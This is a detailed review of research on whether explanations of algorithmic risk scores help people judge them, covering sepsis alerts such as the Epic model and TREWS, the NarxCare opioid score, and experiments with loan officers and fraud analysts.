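Expertise has different effects in different studies because it can mean different things. In an earlier X-ray experiment that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed, correct advice with marked regions improved the accuracy of non-specialists but not of radiologists, who could already read the images. The sonographers were experts in ultrasound but not in judging age by eye, which the model did much better. A senior doctor deciding on blood products may know the medicine thoroughly but be able to check only the inputs to a predicted risk, not the risk itself.

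The older experiments remain useful even as models improve, because they test how people respond to fixed advice. But clinicians may have changed since then. Brown and colleagues cite a survey in which about 66% of American physicians reported using some form of machine learning in their practice by late 2024. People who use these systems daily may read an explanation differently from those who first saw one in 2022.

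Later studies also measure how far clinicians move towards the advice, record what they inspect on the screen, and provide evidence that averages can hide opposite reactions. The advice they test is also closer to real risk scores. However, the risk-score experiments from 2025 and 2026 described here have between 16 and 63 participants, and none reports separately what clinicians did when the score was right and when it was wrong.

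## Clinical risk scores in daily use

In most experiments, clinicians see a risk score for an hour or two. A nurse on a ward may see the same alert on every shift for years and learn what happened to the patients, which gives her evidence about its reliability that no explanation contains. Users had very different experiences with two American sepsis alerts. Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's reaction to an infection, and hospitals want to spot it early because prompt treatment saves lives.

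### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which makes patient record software, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* gives the resulting AUC as 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

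The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute reports that Epic's sepsis prediction model flagged 18% of patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. People who work with such alerts tend to develop alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts because so many are false.

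Many of the correct alerts were also of little use. The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, but only 7% of all cases were ones that it caught and clinicians had missed. About four in five correct alerts were therefore for cases clinicians already knew about. One likely reason is that the original model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor could raise the score by starting treatment.

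Epic objected that the researchers had not done the local tuning the model needs before use. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. One of the researchers says in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis, but Epic's definition relies on billing codes and is too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the model and found an AUC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals.

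### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 emergency and hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. Correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test.

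The new version is clearly better, but the same score means different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory, in Atlanta, needed 37. A patient with a score of 30 would have set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory, so a doctor who moved between them would have to relearn the scale. The researchers did not study whether the model reduced deaths. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 health care organisations still had the original.

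These results count each patient once, whereas the software calculates a new score every 15 minutes. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of counting in 31,951 stays at hospitals near Boston. The usual method uses the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, or from the whole stay if the patient never had sepsis. It gave an AUC of 0.86, with about six false alerts for each true one. When the team instead checked the scores hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

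The usual method overstates the model's accuracy because it ignores false alarms early in the stay of a patient who later develops sepsis. The hourly figures are closer to what a nurse would experience if every high score produced an alert, but they may understate the model's accuracy at other hospitals because the Boston hospitals had not tuned it. At the four systems that had tuned it, the AUC for single scores was 0.75 to 0.86 for predicting sepsis within four hours, but only 2% to 4% of scores above the threshold came in the four hours before sepsis.

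Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after it first goes off. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this, and estimate that muting for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, although most of the remaining alerts would still be false. But Tuttle and colleagues found that with eight hours of muting, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest this happens because an early false alarm mutes a later alert that would have been correct. A hospital that wants to reduce alert fatigue this way should first check which alerts it would lose.

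Neither study tested explanations, but the figures suggest that explanations could do little here. If one alert in 25 is correct, a nurse has to read 25 explanations on average to find one correct alert, and she may well stop reading them before then.

### TREWS and the evidence on deaths

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). It replaced a fixed-rule alert that one doctor called "irritating" because it kept telling him to repeat a blood test. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that TREWS produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient visits to five hospitals. Clinicians recorded a judgment on 89% of the alerts, and on 73% within three hours. Published response rates for most alert systems are between 6% and 45%.

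| | Share of sepsis cases caught | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Original Epic model, Michigan | 33% | 12% |
| Revised Epic model, four health systems | 60%, fixed by the researchers | 13% to 26% |
| Revised Epic model, Boston area | 62% | 14.5% |
| TREWS, five hospitals | 82% | 38% of those evaluated |

The Epic figures in the table count each patient once. The comparison favours TREWS somewhat, because clinicians judged whether its alerts were right after seeing them, while the Epic studies applied set criteria to the records. TREWS also alerted only after a sign of organ damage, which makes sepsis easier to confirm but shortens the warning. Results for emergency department alerts vary widely, and *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier studies in which between 5.8% and 54% of alerts were right.

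A second study from 2022, by Roy Adams and colleagues, focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis at the same five hospitals. TREWS had flagged all of them before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die in hospital than the rest. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the confirmed group, a relative difference of nearly a fifth.

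This is encouraging, but it does not show that TREWS saved those lives. The study did not randomly assign patients to prompt or slow responses, and every patient in the comparison had an alert. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts sooner when a patient's sepsis was easier to recognise and treat, or when the ward had more staff, and either could lower the death rate regardless of the software. The adjustment could account only for differences that the hospitals had recorded. Suchi Saria, who led the research, also founded Bayesian Health, a company that sells the technology. Because every clinician had access to the same explanation, the study cannot show whether explanations made a difference.

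### How TREWS users came to trust it

As an explanation, TREWS listed the patient's measurements, with stars beside the most important. The software chose which to star by replacing one value at a time with the population average. The same method gave the duplicated card-use figures no credit in the earlier example.

Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and 7 nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at one of the hospitals. None fully understood the model, and some wrongly believed it checked each measurement against a fixed limit, as the old alert had. They did not think knowing the reasons for a particular alert would change their decisions, and they had little time to look at features such as the stars.

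Clinicians came to trust the alert mainly by watching how it performed with different patients. Many had started using it because a colleague or head of department recommended it, or because they had read how the developers tested it. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in those tests resembled his own. Clinicians also valued being able to question the developers. Partly because users asked for it, the developers had delayed the alerts until organ damage appeared, when a doctor could check for it at the bedside.

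The interviewers asked clinicians what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared. Some suggested evidence from trials. Others said they would be convinced if they dismissed an alert and the patient turned out to have sepsis. However, a single memorable case is a poor guide to how often alerts are right. Several clinicians worried about over-reliance, and one had seen colleagues stop assessing patients and follow a tool's recommendations instead.

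Clinicians who have not yet used a system seem to care more about how it works. Before one hospital introduced a sepsis alert, clinicians interviewed for *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* wanted to know how the developers had built the model and which factors it used. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* and concluded that explanations matter most for initial trust and less as people gain experience. This fits the TREWS interviews, but the Australian clinicians saw only a prototype, so they were partly predicting how their trust would develop.

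The same clinicians were not much troubled when two explanation methods gave different reasons for one alert, provided the alert was accurate. However, they saw only alerts that had proved correct. A doctor on a ward doesn't yet know whether an alert is correct, and conflicting reasons might be her only hint that something is wrong with it.

### Opening an explanation only after a disagreement

Wu, Vera and colleagues (*Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, 2026) asked 16 HIV care staff in South Carolina to try a mock-up of a tool that predicts viral failure, when treatment no longer keeps the virus suppressed. One clinician said they would open the explanation if the tool rated a patient high risk but they judged the risk moderate or low. Of cases where the two agreed, the clinician said, "I don't know that I would click to have a better explanation."

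Consulting the explanation only when the clinician and the score disagree is a sensible way to save time, and the explanation might settle the disagreement. But this practice can't catch an error that the clinician and the score share, such as one caused by a mistyped breathing rate.

Other participants wanted explanations to help them decide what to do. One said that if homelessness contributed 15 percentage points to a 67% risk, he might ask a social worker to find the patient housing. That could be good care, but the 15 points are an attribution, not an estimate of the effect of housing. The patient's risk might fall by much more or much less than that once he had a home. The example was hypothetical because the model had no housing data, which several participants saw as a serious gap.

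In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025), five Danish psychologists tried a model that predicts which of four treatments suits a patient. They first worked out how the model made its predictions, then judged how certain those predictions were, and then decided when they would rely on them. They would let the model send clear cases to an interview, but not reject anyone. All five objected that it couldn't process what patients had written in their own words.

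Explanations did help with one invented patient, whose questionnaire scores were all low. The model predicted a specific phobia, and its explanation pointed to the answer in which the patient had reported one. Several of the psychologists had overlooked that answer. With the explanation, they could check the model's reason against the file and correct their own view, as advocates of explanations hope.

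Agreement with the psychologists' own judgment was a weaker basis for trust. One psychologist trusted the model more because it had agreed with her, then added, "But who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well." She had seen no data on its accuracy. Once the psychologists trusted the model, a disagreement made them pause but did not change their general opinion of it. If the early agreement came from easy cases, they could trust the model too much on harder ones.

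Clinicians can also accept only part of a recommendation. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Venkatesh Sivaraman and colleagues watched 24 intensive-care clinicians use AI advice on treating sepsis in real past cases. Explanations generally raised their confidence in the AI. Some ignored its advice and some trusted it, but clinicians often followed one part and rejected or delayed another, which the researchers call negotiation. A doctor might accept a drug to raise blood pressure but wait before giving more fluid. A study that recorded only agreement or disagreement would misclassify that decision.

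### What interviews leave open

The TREWS interviews examined a tool in routine use, unlike the studies of HIV care, mental health, Australian intensive care and sepsis treatment advice. But the interviewees had kept using a successful system and agreed to talk about it. Staff who ignored its alerts may have had different views.

Interviews and observation are good at revealing what experiments tend to miss. An experiment puts the explanation on the screen and gives people time to read it, so it can't show that busy staff rarely look at one. A test of accuracy also wouldn't show that someone mistakes an attribution for a cause.

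But clinicians can't reliably report how an explanation affected them. The TREWS users thought that seeing the reasons for an alert would not change their decisions, but they may be wrong. In the blood-product experiment, too, doctors' reported trust was a poor guide to what they did. To measure the effect, a hospital could show explanations with a random half of its alerts and compare how often staff accepted true and false alerts in each half. None of the TREWS or Epic studies described here did this.

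### NarxCare

Ward staff usually find out within days whether an alert was right, but a pharmacist who refuses to fill a prescription may never learn whether the patient was at risk, and so has little experience to draw on when judging how much to trust the risk score.

American prescribers and pharmacists consult NarxCare, a program sold by Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss Health), before prescribing or dispensing opioids and other controlled drugs. It analyses state prescription records and gives each patient several scores from 0 to 999, including one for the risk of overdose. It also shows some of the information behind the scores, such as how many prescribers and pharmacies the patient has used. As with eCARTv5, the score is not a percentage.

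Little independent evidence has been published on the overdose score. Gerald Cochran and colleagues tested a related NarxCare score in 2021 by comparing it with pharmacy patients' answers to a questionnaire about substance use. This comparison can show whether the score identifies people who report risky drug use, but not how many people with a given score later overdose.

The best-known complaint comes from a 2021 *Wired* article by Maia Szalavitz. A woman with endometriosis, whom the article calls Kathryn, said that a hospital had stopped her opioid treatment and sent her home still in severe pain. Her gynaecologist then dropped her as a patient in a letter that cited a NarxCare report. Kathryn came to believe that medicines for her sick dogs had raised her scores, because pharmacies record a pet's prescriptions under the owner's name. The software's use of prescription records is documented,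 but the claim that the dogs' medicines caused her treatment to end is her allegation. One case also can't show how often patients lose treatment because of a score.

NarxCare's maker says its score is not meant to replace a doctor's judgment, but that doesn't establish how clinicians actually use it. A cautious pharmacist may find it safer to refuse a patient with a high score than to fill the prescription and have to defend that decision later.

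If Kathryn's account is right, the explanation would have been faithful to the model but misleading. The screen would correctly have listed several controlled drugs from several prescribers, which a pharmacist could easily have taken as a sign of misuse. Kathryn was the person most likely to notice that some of the drugs were for her dogs, but the American credit laws that entitle a refused borrower to reasons don't cover a refused prescription.

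## Experiments and field studies in lending

In laboratory experiments on loan decisions, explanations have mostly not helped people tell good advice from bad. In the largest comparison of explanation screens, explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Field experiments with working loan evaluators have had better results. The two kinds of study differ in who took part and in how much participants knew about each borrower, and either difference could explain the different results.

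The four main laboratory experiments recruited more than 3,200 people online, not from banks. Cau and Spano's participants rated their experience of approving loans at an average of 1.8 on a scale from 1 (none) to 5. These experiments therefore show how explanations affect newcomers to lending.

### A dashboard, a chatbot and a language model

In a study by He and colleagues, 306 people judged whether each of ten loan applicants was creditworthy, before and after seeing an AI's prediction. Each profile had 11 details, such as income, loan amount and credit history. The AI's predictions were correct for seven of the ten applicants.

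One group saw only the prediction. A second group also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP, a counterfactual and a tool for changing the applicant's details and running the model again. A third group got the same explanations from a chatbot operated with buttons. The fourth group's chatbot also prompted them to compare the AI's reasons with the three reasons they had given for their own first decision. The fifth group could type any question to an agent built on GPT-4, which ran the same explanation software and put the results into prose.

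| What people saw | Accuracy | Agreed with right advice | Agreed with wrong advice | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62% | 76% | 70% | 0.57 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 85% | 0.29 |
| Chatbot | 67% | 90% | 87% | 0.23 |
| Chatbot with comparison | 64% | 85% | 85% | 0.26 |
| Language-model agent | 63% | 87% | 93% | 0.11 |

The two agreement columns are calculated from the published averages. Overall agreement rose from 74% with the prediction alone to between 85% and 89% with explanations. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and every group scored below the 70% it would have reached by copying the AI.

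People who saw only the prediction agreed with right advice slightly more often than with wrong advice. That difference almost disappeared among people who had the dashboard or either chatbot. People with the language-model agent agreed with wrong advice more often than with right advice.

Relative self-reliance, the share of cases in which people kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong, fell sharply in all four groups that saw explanations. Each person's figure is crude because nobody could have more than three such cases, but the fall was statistically significant in every group. Explanations also led people to accept more of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes, though this improvement was significant only for the simpler chatbot.

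The trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed most of this. People with the dashboard or a chatbot rated the AI as easier to understand and predict, but their ratings of its reliability and their general trust in it did not change significantly.

He and colleagues also asked people which three details had mattered most to their decisions and compared the answers with the SHAP ranking. Of the groups with explanations, the language-model agent's users matched the ranking least well, although the agent worked from computed explanations rather than guessing the model's reasons. These users also spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 minutes for people who saw only the prediction. The researchers suspect that fluent explanations led people to overestimate how well they understood the model. They did not test that directly, and they added the agent as a follow-up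 outside their registered plan, so another experiment should check the result.

### Counterfactuals and stated confidence

Cau and Spano asked 288 people to make eight practice loan decisions with feedback, then eight test decisions with a bonus of 12 pence for each correct one. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence in that recommendation and its overall accuracy. Four more groups saw the same information plus a different type of explanation each: a SHAP chart, counterfactuals, a rule or similar cases.

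No type of explanation clearly improved accuracy. Counterfactuals came closest, with a p-value of 0.015, but the researchers had set a stricter threshold of 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses. This comparison was with the group that had no AI, so even a clear gain would have combined the effects of the recommendation and the explanation. According to the paper's abstract, counterfactuals improved overall accuracy, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. The researchers found no differences in accuracy among the groups that had the AI, but each group had only about 48 people, so by a rough calculation the experiment could easily have missed differences smaller than about 12 percentage points.

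In an unplanned analysis, counterfactuals raised agreement with the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong, as a good explanation should. People also found decisions easier with counterfactuals, even though they rated these explanations as harder to understand than SHAP charts. If another experiment confirms this, a lender that chooses the explanation its staff find clearest could be choosing the wrong one. But the researchers ran many such tests, so a few striking results would be likely by chance.

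The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect. People followed confident recommendations far more often. This was a mistake on these loans, because the AI was right on two of the four where it was confident and three of the four where it was not. Overall, people who saw the AI's advice agreed with 70% of its right recommendations and 77% of its wrong ones.

Those figures are a poor guide to how often people would go wrong at work. The model was right on 83% of held-out test cases, but only five times out of eight on the loans the researchers chose for the experiment. The experiment is better evidence that an uncalibrated confidence figure can mislead people. Cau and Spano tried several standard methods of calibrating the model, but none helped much.

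### Predicted profit as an explanation

A lender could also explain an AI's recommendation by showing its expected consequences. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a pilot study with 121 people and past Lending Club loans. One group saw only the AI's recommendation. Another also saw the predicted financial result of lending and of not lending. The third saw how important each of six borrower details was to the model in general, so the importance scores were the same for every loan.

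Each person judged 12 loans, and the AI was wrong on four of them. People followed its wrong advice 62.0% of the time with no explanation, 62.5% with the importance scores and 70.9% with the predicted results. The rise to 70.9% could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Accuracy was almost the same in the three groups (65.9%, 66.9% and 65.5%) because people who saw predicted results also followed more of the right advice.

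Most of the extra agreement came from recommendations to refuse a loan because it would lose money. People followed these recommendations 80.6% of the time when they came with an explanation, compared with 70.7% for similar recommendations without one. The researchers had expected this because people tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, but the difference was again too uncertain to rely on (p = 0.08).

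A predicted loss is the model's risk prediction in another unit, not a separate reason for the recommendation. If the model overestimates a borrower's risk, it will also overestimate the loss, and the loan officer has nothing to check that figure against. A SHAP chart at least shows an input that the officer can compare with the borrower's file.

In all three experiments, though, that comparison could achieve little, because participants were given much the same details as the model and usually knew nothing more about the borrower. They could disagree about how much a late payment mattered, for example, but had no way to discover that it was someone else's. The experiments therefore left out the situation in which an explanation is most likely to help, when the person reading it knows something relevant that is missing from the model's data.

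### Reasons that reveal discrimination

An explanation can also show that a score depends on something it should not. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) tested what people do with such information and whether they want it. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that 2,512 people acted as loan officers and considered requests from unemployed borrowers for $10,000 loans. The borrowers were presented in pairs, and the AI put one person's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and approve both loans.

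The borrowers and the money were real. According to the study's registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), a participant's response would determine what a private American lender did if the researchers drew that response at random. The registration describes three versions of the explanation. The first was a vague account of how a neural network predicts risk, the second added SHAP reasons based only on the borrower's finances, and the third included race and gender among the SHAP reasons.

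When the reasons showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the two borrowers equally. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, gives this as a relative increase of 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%.

This is good evidence that an explanation can change a loan decision, but not that it helps people spot wrong predictions. A score that penalises women could still predict defaults accurately. Such discrimination is illegal under American credit law, so an officer might be right to override the score even if the borrower later defaulted. The measures of appropriate reliance described earlier would count that override as a mistake.

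People can react to discrimination only if the explanation reveals it. A model might use the applicant's university, which can be closely related to gender, but "university" would look harmless to a loan officer who didn't know that. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants judge loan applicants with advice from a biased model, with or without explanations. Some also receive a warning that models can discriminate through such related details.

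### Choosing not to see the explanation

Chan also let many participants decide what information they wanted. About 80% chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% the explanation, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

The way participants were paid affected whether they chose to see the prediction and the explanation. Some received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others could earn a dollar if the loan was repaid. Altiorem reports that the second group was keener to see the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. Harvard Business School AI Institute puts the difference at about 10 points in a version of the experiment that drew attention to fairness.

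The rest of the results don't fit the idea that people skip an explanation simply to save time. The difference between the two payment groups almost vanished when the researchers replaced race and gender with arbitrary details, such as whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even. It also shrank when participants expected the explanation to cover only finances. Chan concludes that people with money at stake preferred not to know whether the profitable choice was discriminatory.

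Other participants disapproved of accepting a biased recommendation. When they could pay a small amount to reduce someone else's bonus, they took 13.3% of the earnings of people who had accepted one and whose bonus depended on repayment. Penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender affected the risk assessment.

A dollar is a tiny incentive beside the pay of a loan officer, who may also fear being held responsible for discrimination, so the effect's size at a real lender could be quite different. Still, if a lender puts its explanations behind a button, the staff who most need to see a troubling reason may be the least likely to press it. Even if a refusal notice gives the applicant accurate reasons, the officer may never have looked at them.

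### Combining an explanation with private knowledge

A second experiment by Chan gave participants information the model lacked, which the earlier loan studies had not done. Participants predicted whether a previous borrower had repaid a loan. In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's example, the AI labels a loan "high risk", and the borrower has a two-year employment gap. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation that showed whether the gap was the reason for the label. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

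This knowledge should make the explanation more valuable, because the participant needs it to tell whether the gap led to the label. If it did, the model has probably treated a student as someone who lost a job, and the participant should discount the score. If the gap contributed little, the score depends mostly on other factors, and the certificate is a much weaker reason to doubt it.

Participants instead offered 25.6% less for the explanation after learning about the certificate, perhaps because they felt they already knew enough about the gap. When the researchers took people through the argument step by step, those people offered 23.7% more.

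This result raises a difficulty for the main practical argument in favour of explanations, which is that people can combine the model's reasons with their own knowledge. Chan found that people tend not to anticipate the value of doing so, even in a simple case with money at stake. A short tutorial seems to help, at least immediately afterwards. But the experiment measured what people would pay for an explanation, and someone who undervalues an explanation beforehand may still use it well when it is already on the screen.

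### Loan evaluators who could see the reasons

*The Power of Disagreement* reports a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The researchers varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant. One of the researchers, Tian Lu of Arizona State University, explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that they also varied whether evaluators could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation.

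Lu's own account makes clear that the experiment tested explanations, although the article's introduction makes it sound like a test of simply encouraging loan officers to question the AI.

The algorithm was very accurate, so following it was usually the right choice. Evaluators who saw its reasons didn't override it much more often than the others did, but their overrides were more likely to correct a mistake. Together, the evaluators and the algorithm did better than either did alone. The improvement came from fairly few cases, and evaluators who disagreed too often made worse decisions.

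In the experiment by He and colleagues, people who saw explanations followed the AI more often but didn't choose better. The evaluators in Lu's study chose better while following the AI about as often as before, which is the result supporters of explanations hope for. In the interview, Lu describes the direction of these effects but not their size, so it isn't clear how much a lender would gain.

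Lu says the most useful disagreements came when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other or the facts of the case. Suppose a model recommends refusing an applicant and lists a long record of punctual payments as the main factor. That explanation would give an evaluator grounds to suspect a mistake, which the recommendation alone would not.

Such a contradiction could also come from a poor explanation of a sound score, and an evaluator who overrode the score because of it would be rejecting good advice. In Lu's experiment, contradictions were apparently a useful warning on average, but they might be less useful to a lender with a less stable explanation method.

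The main benefit was fewer wrongful refusals, without a significant increase in loans to people who later defaulted. Wrongful refusals are difficult to measure because nobody normally finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Researchers have to persuade the company to lend to some of these applicants anyway, or estimate what would have happened. If the reduction in wrongful refusals was estimated, it is less certain than a count of actual defaults.

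### When more information helps

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang studied the combination of information and explanations in a two-stage field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators made significantly better approval decisions when they had both the machine's explanations and a large amount of information about the borrower. Their predictions became more accurate and their decisions less biased by gender.

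The researchers started from theories that people think either quickly, by habit, or slowly and deliberately, and that they make the effort to deliberate only under certain conditions. They conclude that an explanation alongside plenty of information led evaluators to reconsider their first judgment and notice connections in the data that they had overlooked. The experiment provides more direct evidence that decisions improved than that they improved for this reason.

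A simpler account would also fit. An evaluator with only a few details about a borrower has little to compare an explanation with, whereas a fuller file lets her check whether the rest of the record supports the model's reason. In W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025), Lu makes the related point that collaboration is valuable because people and AI have different strengths and weaknesses. If either account is right, the laboratory experiments may have found so little benefit partly because their participants had so little information.

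More information could also overwhelm people, especially if they have less than a minute for each decision, as fraud analysts often do. Despite the microloan company's result, a lender should test whether its own staff can use extra details before adding them to the screen.

Lu worked on both field experiments, and both varied the amount of information as well as whether evaluators saw explanations, so they support each other less than two unrelated studies would. They should not count as independent confirmation unless they involved different evaluators and loans. Microloan evaluators also make many small, similar decisions. A manager who assesses a few large businesses each week has more time to study each explanation but fewer chances to learn when the model's reasons are a useful warning.

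### Discretion without a test of explanations

Some of the best-known field research on lending examines whether people should be able to change a model's score at all. In a randomized trial published in 2020, Anna Costello, Andrea Down and Mihir Mehta gave some of 428 lenders discretion to adjust a model-based credit score. The trial varied the lenders' discretion, not the reasons they saw for the score, so it can't show whether explanations improve their adjustments.

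In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) examined how loan officers departed from AI recommendations at a financial technology company that lends to small businesses, and estimated how much the officers' decisions added to loan profits compared with following the AI's recommendations. Officers added more when decisions involved more soft information, meaning facts that are hard to record as numbers, such as an owner's reputation among suppliers. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

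*The Value of Man in AI and Man*, a slide presentation of the same research, gives personal connections with borrowers and pressure to meet targets as examples of such conflicts. It also lists algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software, among the likely drawbacks of human intervention. A better explanation would not stop an officer from approving a friend's loan, because the officer has not misunderstood the score. A better explanation could have more effect on an officer who distrusts the model because its workings are hidden.

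The company's model uses about 20,000 variables, which makes the officer's job harder to define, because those variables may already include signs of things she thinks only she knows. Suppose she hears that a firm has lost its biggest customer. If the model has already raised the firm's risk because its bank deposits are falling, she would count the same bad news twice by raising the risk again. An explanation that listed falling deposits as a main factor could prevent this. An explanation that named only three or four variables might leave the deposits out, and she could wrongly conclude that the score didn't reflect them.

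The study can't show whether explanations had any such effect, because it compares officers and loans under different conditions, not decisions made with and without explanations. The researchers also didn't randomly assign which loans involved soft information or which officers faced conflicts of interest, so other differences between the loans could account for part of the pattern. The findings still help identify where to test explanations, and the most promising place is among officers who have real soft information and no strong motive to misuse it.

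A larger trial with loan officers is under way. Su (2025), in *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, registered a plan to study 200 loan officers and 5,000 applications. Half the officers work without an AI assistant, and the rest use one of two versions of an assistant trained on the bank's past loans. The researchers record the officer's and the AI's assessments and the final decision, which should show whether officers follow the AI more often when its assessment is better.

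The registration doesn't specify how the two versions differ. If only one gives reasons, the trial could be the most direct test of explanations on working bank staff. If both do, it will measure the value of the whole assistant, as several of the clinical experiments did. The trial is due to run until September 2027. Its main outcomes are the approval rate and how well the approved loans perform, so it may provide more evidence about the bad loans that officers avoid than about the good borrowers they turn away.

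## Experiments and cases in fraud detection

Two experiments gave professional fraud analysts real payments and scores from a model already in use, and neither found that explanations clearly improved their decisions. Both were closer to ordinary work than the laboratory experiments on lending, whose participants were new to the task. However, the risk score itself had opposite effects, lowering the analysts' accuracy in the 2021 experiment and raising it in the 2022 experiment.

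### The payments analysts see

Both experiments took place at the online retailer described earlier. Its model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. Software approves the 82.1% of payments that score below 500 out of 1,000 and refuses the 3.2% that score above 617. Analysts decide the rest, about one payment in seven, and a few others flagged by the retailer's rules.

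The score is much less informative within this review band than across all payments, because analysts see only the payments that can't be decided by score alone, and these all have similar scores. Only 15% of the payments in the band are fraudulent, so a payment that scores 560 is more suspicious than most payments but still probably legitimate.

Suppose a payment scores 560 because a new delivery address raises the score and a five-year-old account lowers it. An explanation can list both factors, but the score already reflects them, and it's still unclear whether the payment is fraudulent. The explanation helps the analyst only if she has information the model lacked, such as that the new address is a parcel locker. She may be the only person who sees the reasons, because the AI Act's right to an explanation doesn't cover systems that detect financial fraud.

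### The 2021 experiment

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested three analysts in three stages. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then also the score, and finally also an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a payment down each decision tree and credits each input with the change in the prediction when the tree tests that input. Every explanation listed the six inputs that contributed most, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it. The analysts had to approve or decline each payment, and the researchers chose the sample so that half the payments were fraudulent.

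| What analysts saw | Decisions | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 60 seconds |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 45 seconds |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 46 seconds |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50 seconds |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43 seconds |

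The score made analysts 15 seconds faster but 11 percentage points less accurate. Their accuracy fell to 51%, about what they would have achieved by approving everything. The fall had a p-value of 0.08, below the researchers' threshold of 0.10 but above the usual 0.05.

Accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 points higher with explanations than with the score alone, but still lower than with no score at all. None of the gains over the score alone was statistically significant. The researchers had planned the last stage to detect differences of about 15 points, so they could easily have missed a real gain of this size. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described the gain as statistically significant, contrary to the original paper.

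Jesus and colleagues also had all three analysts review some of the same payments. Pairs of analysts agreed 77% of the time with the data alone and 63% with the score. With explanations, agreement ranged from 64% for SHAP to 85% for LIME. Judging by the exact percentages, the analysts shared only 10 to 13 payments, so this is weak evidence that LIME makes analysts more consistent.

### Different reasons for the same payment

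The experiment also shows how much explanation methods can disagree in a working system. Jesus and colleagues compared the six inputs that each method listed for the same payment. SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53.0% of them, or about three of the six. LIME shared 41.0% with SHAP and only 23.5% with TreeInterpreter. An analyst could therefore check different things depending on which method the firm had installed.

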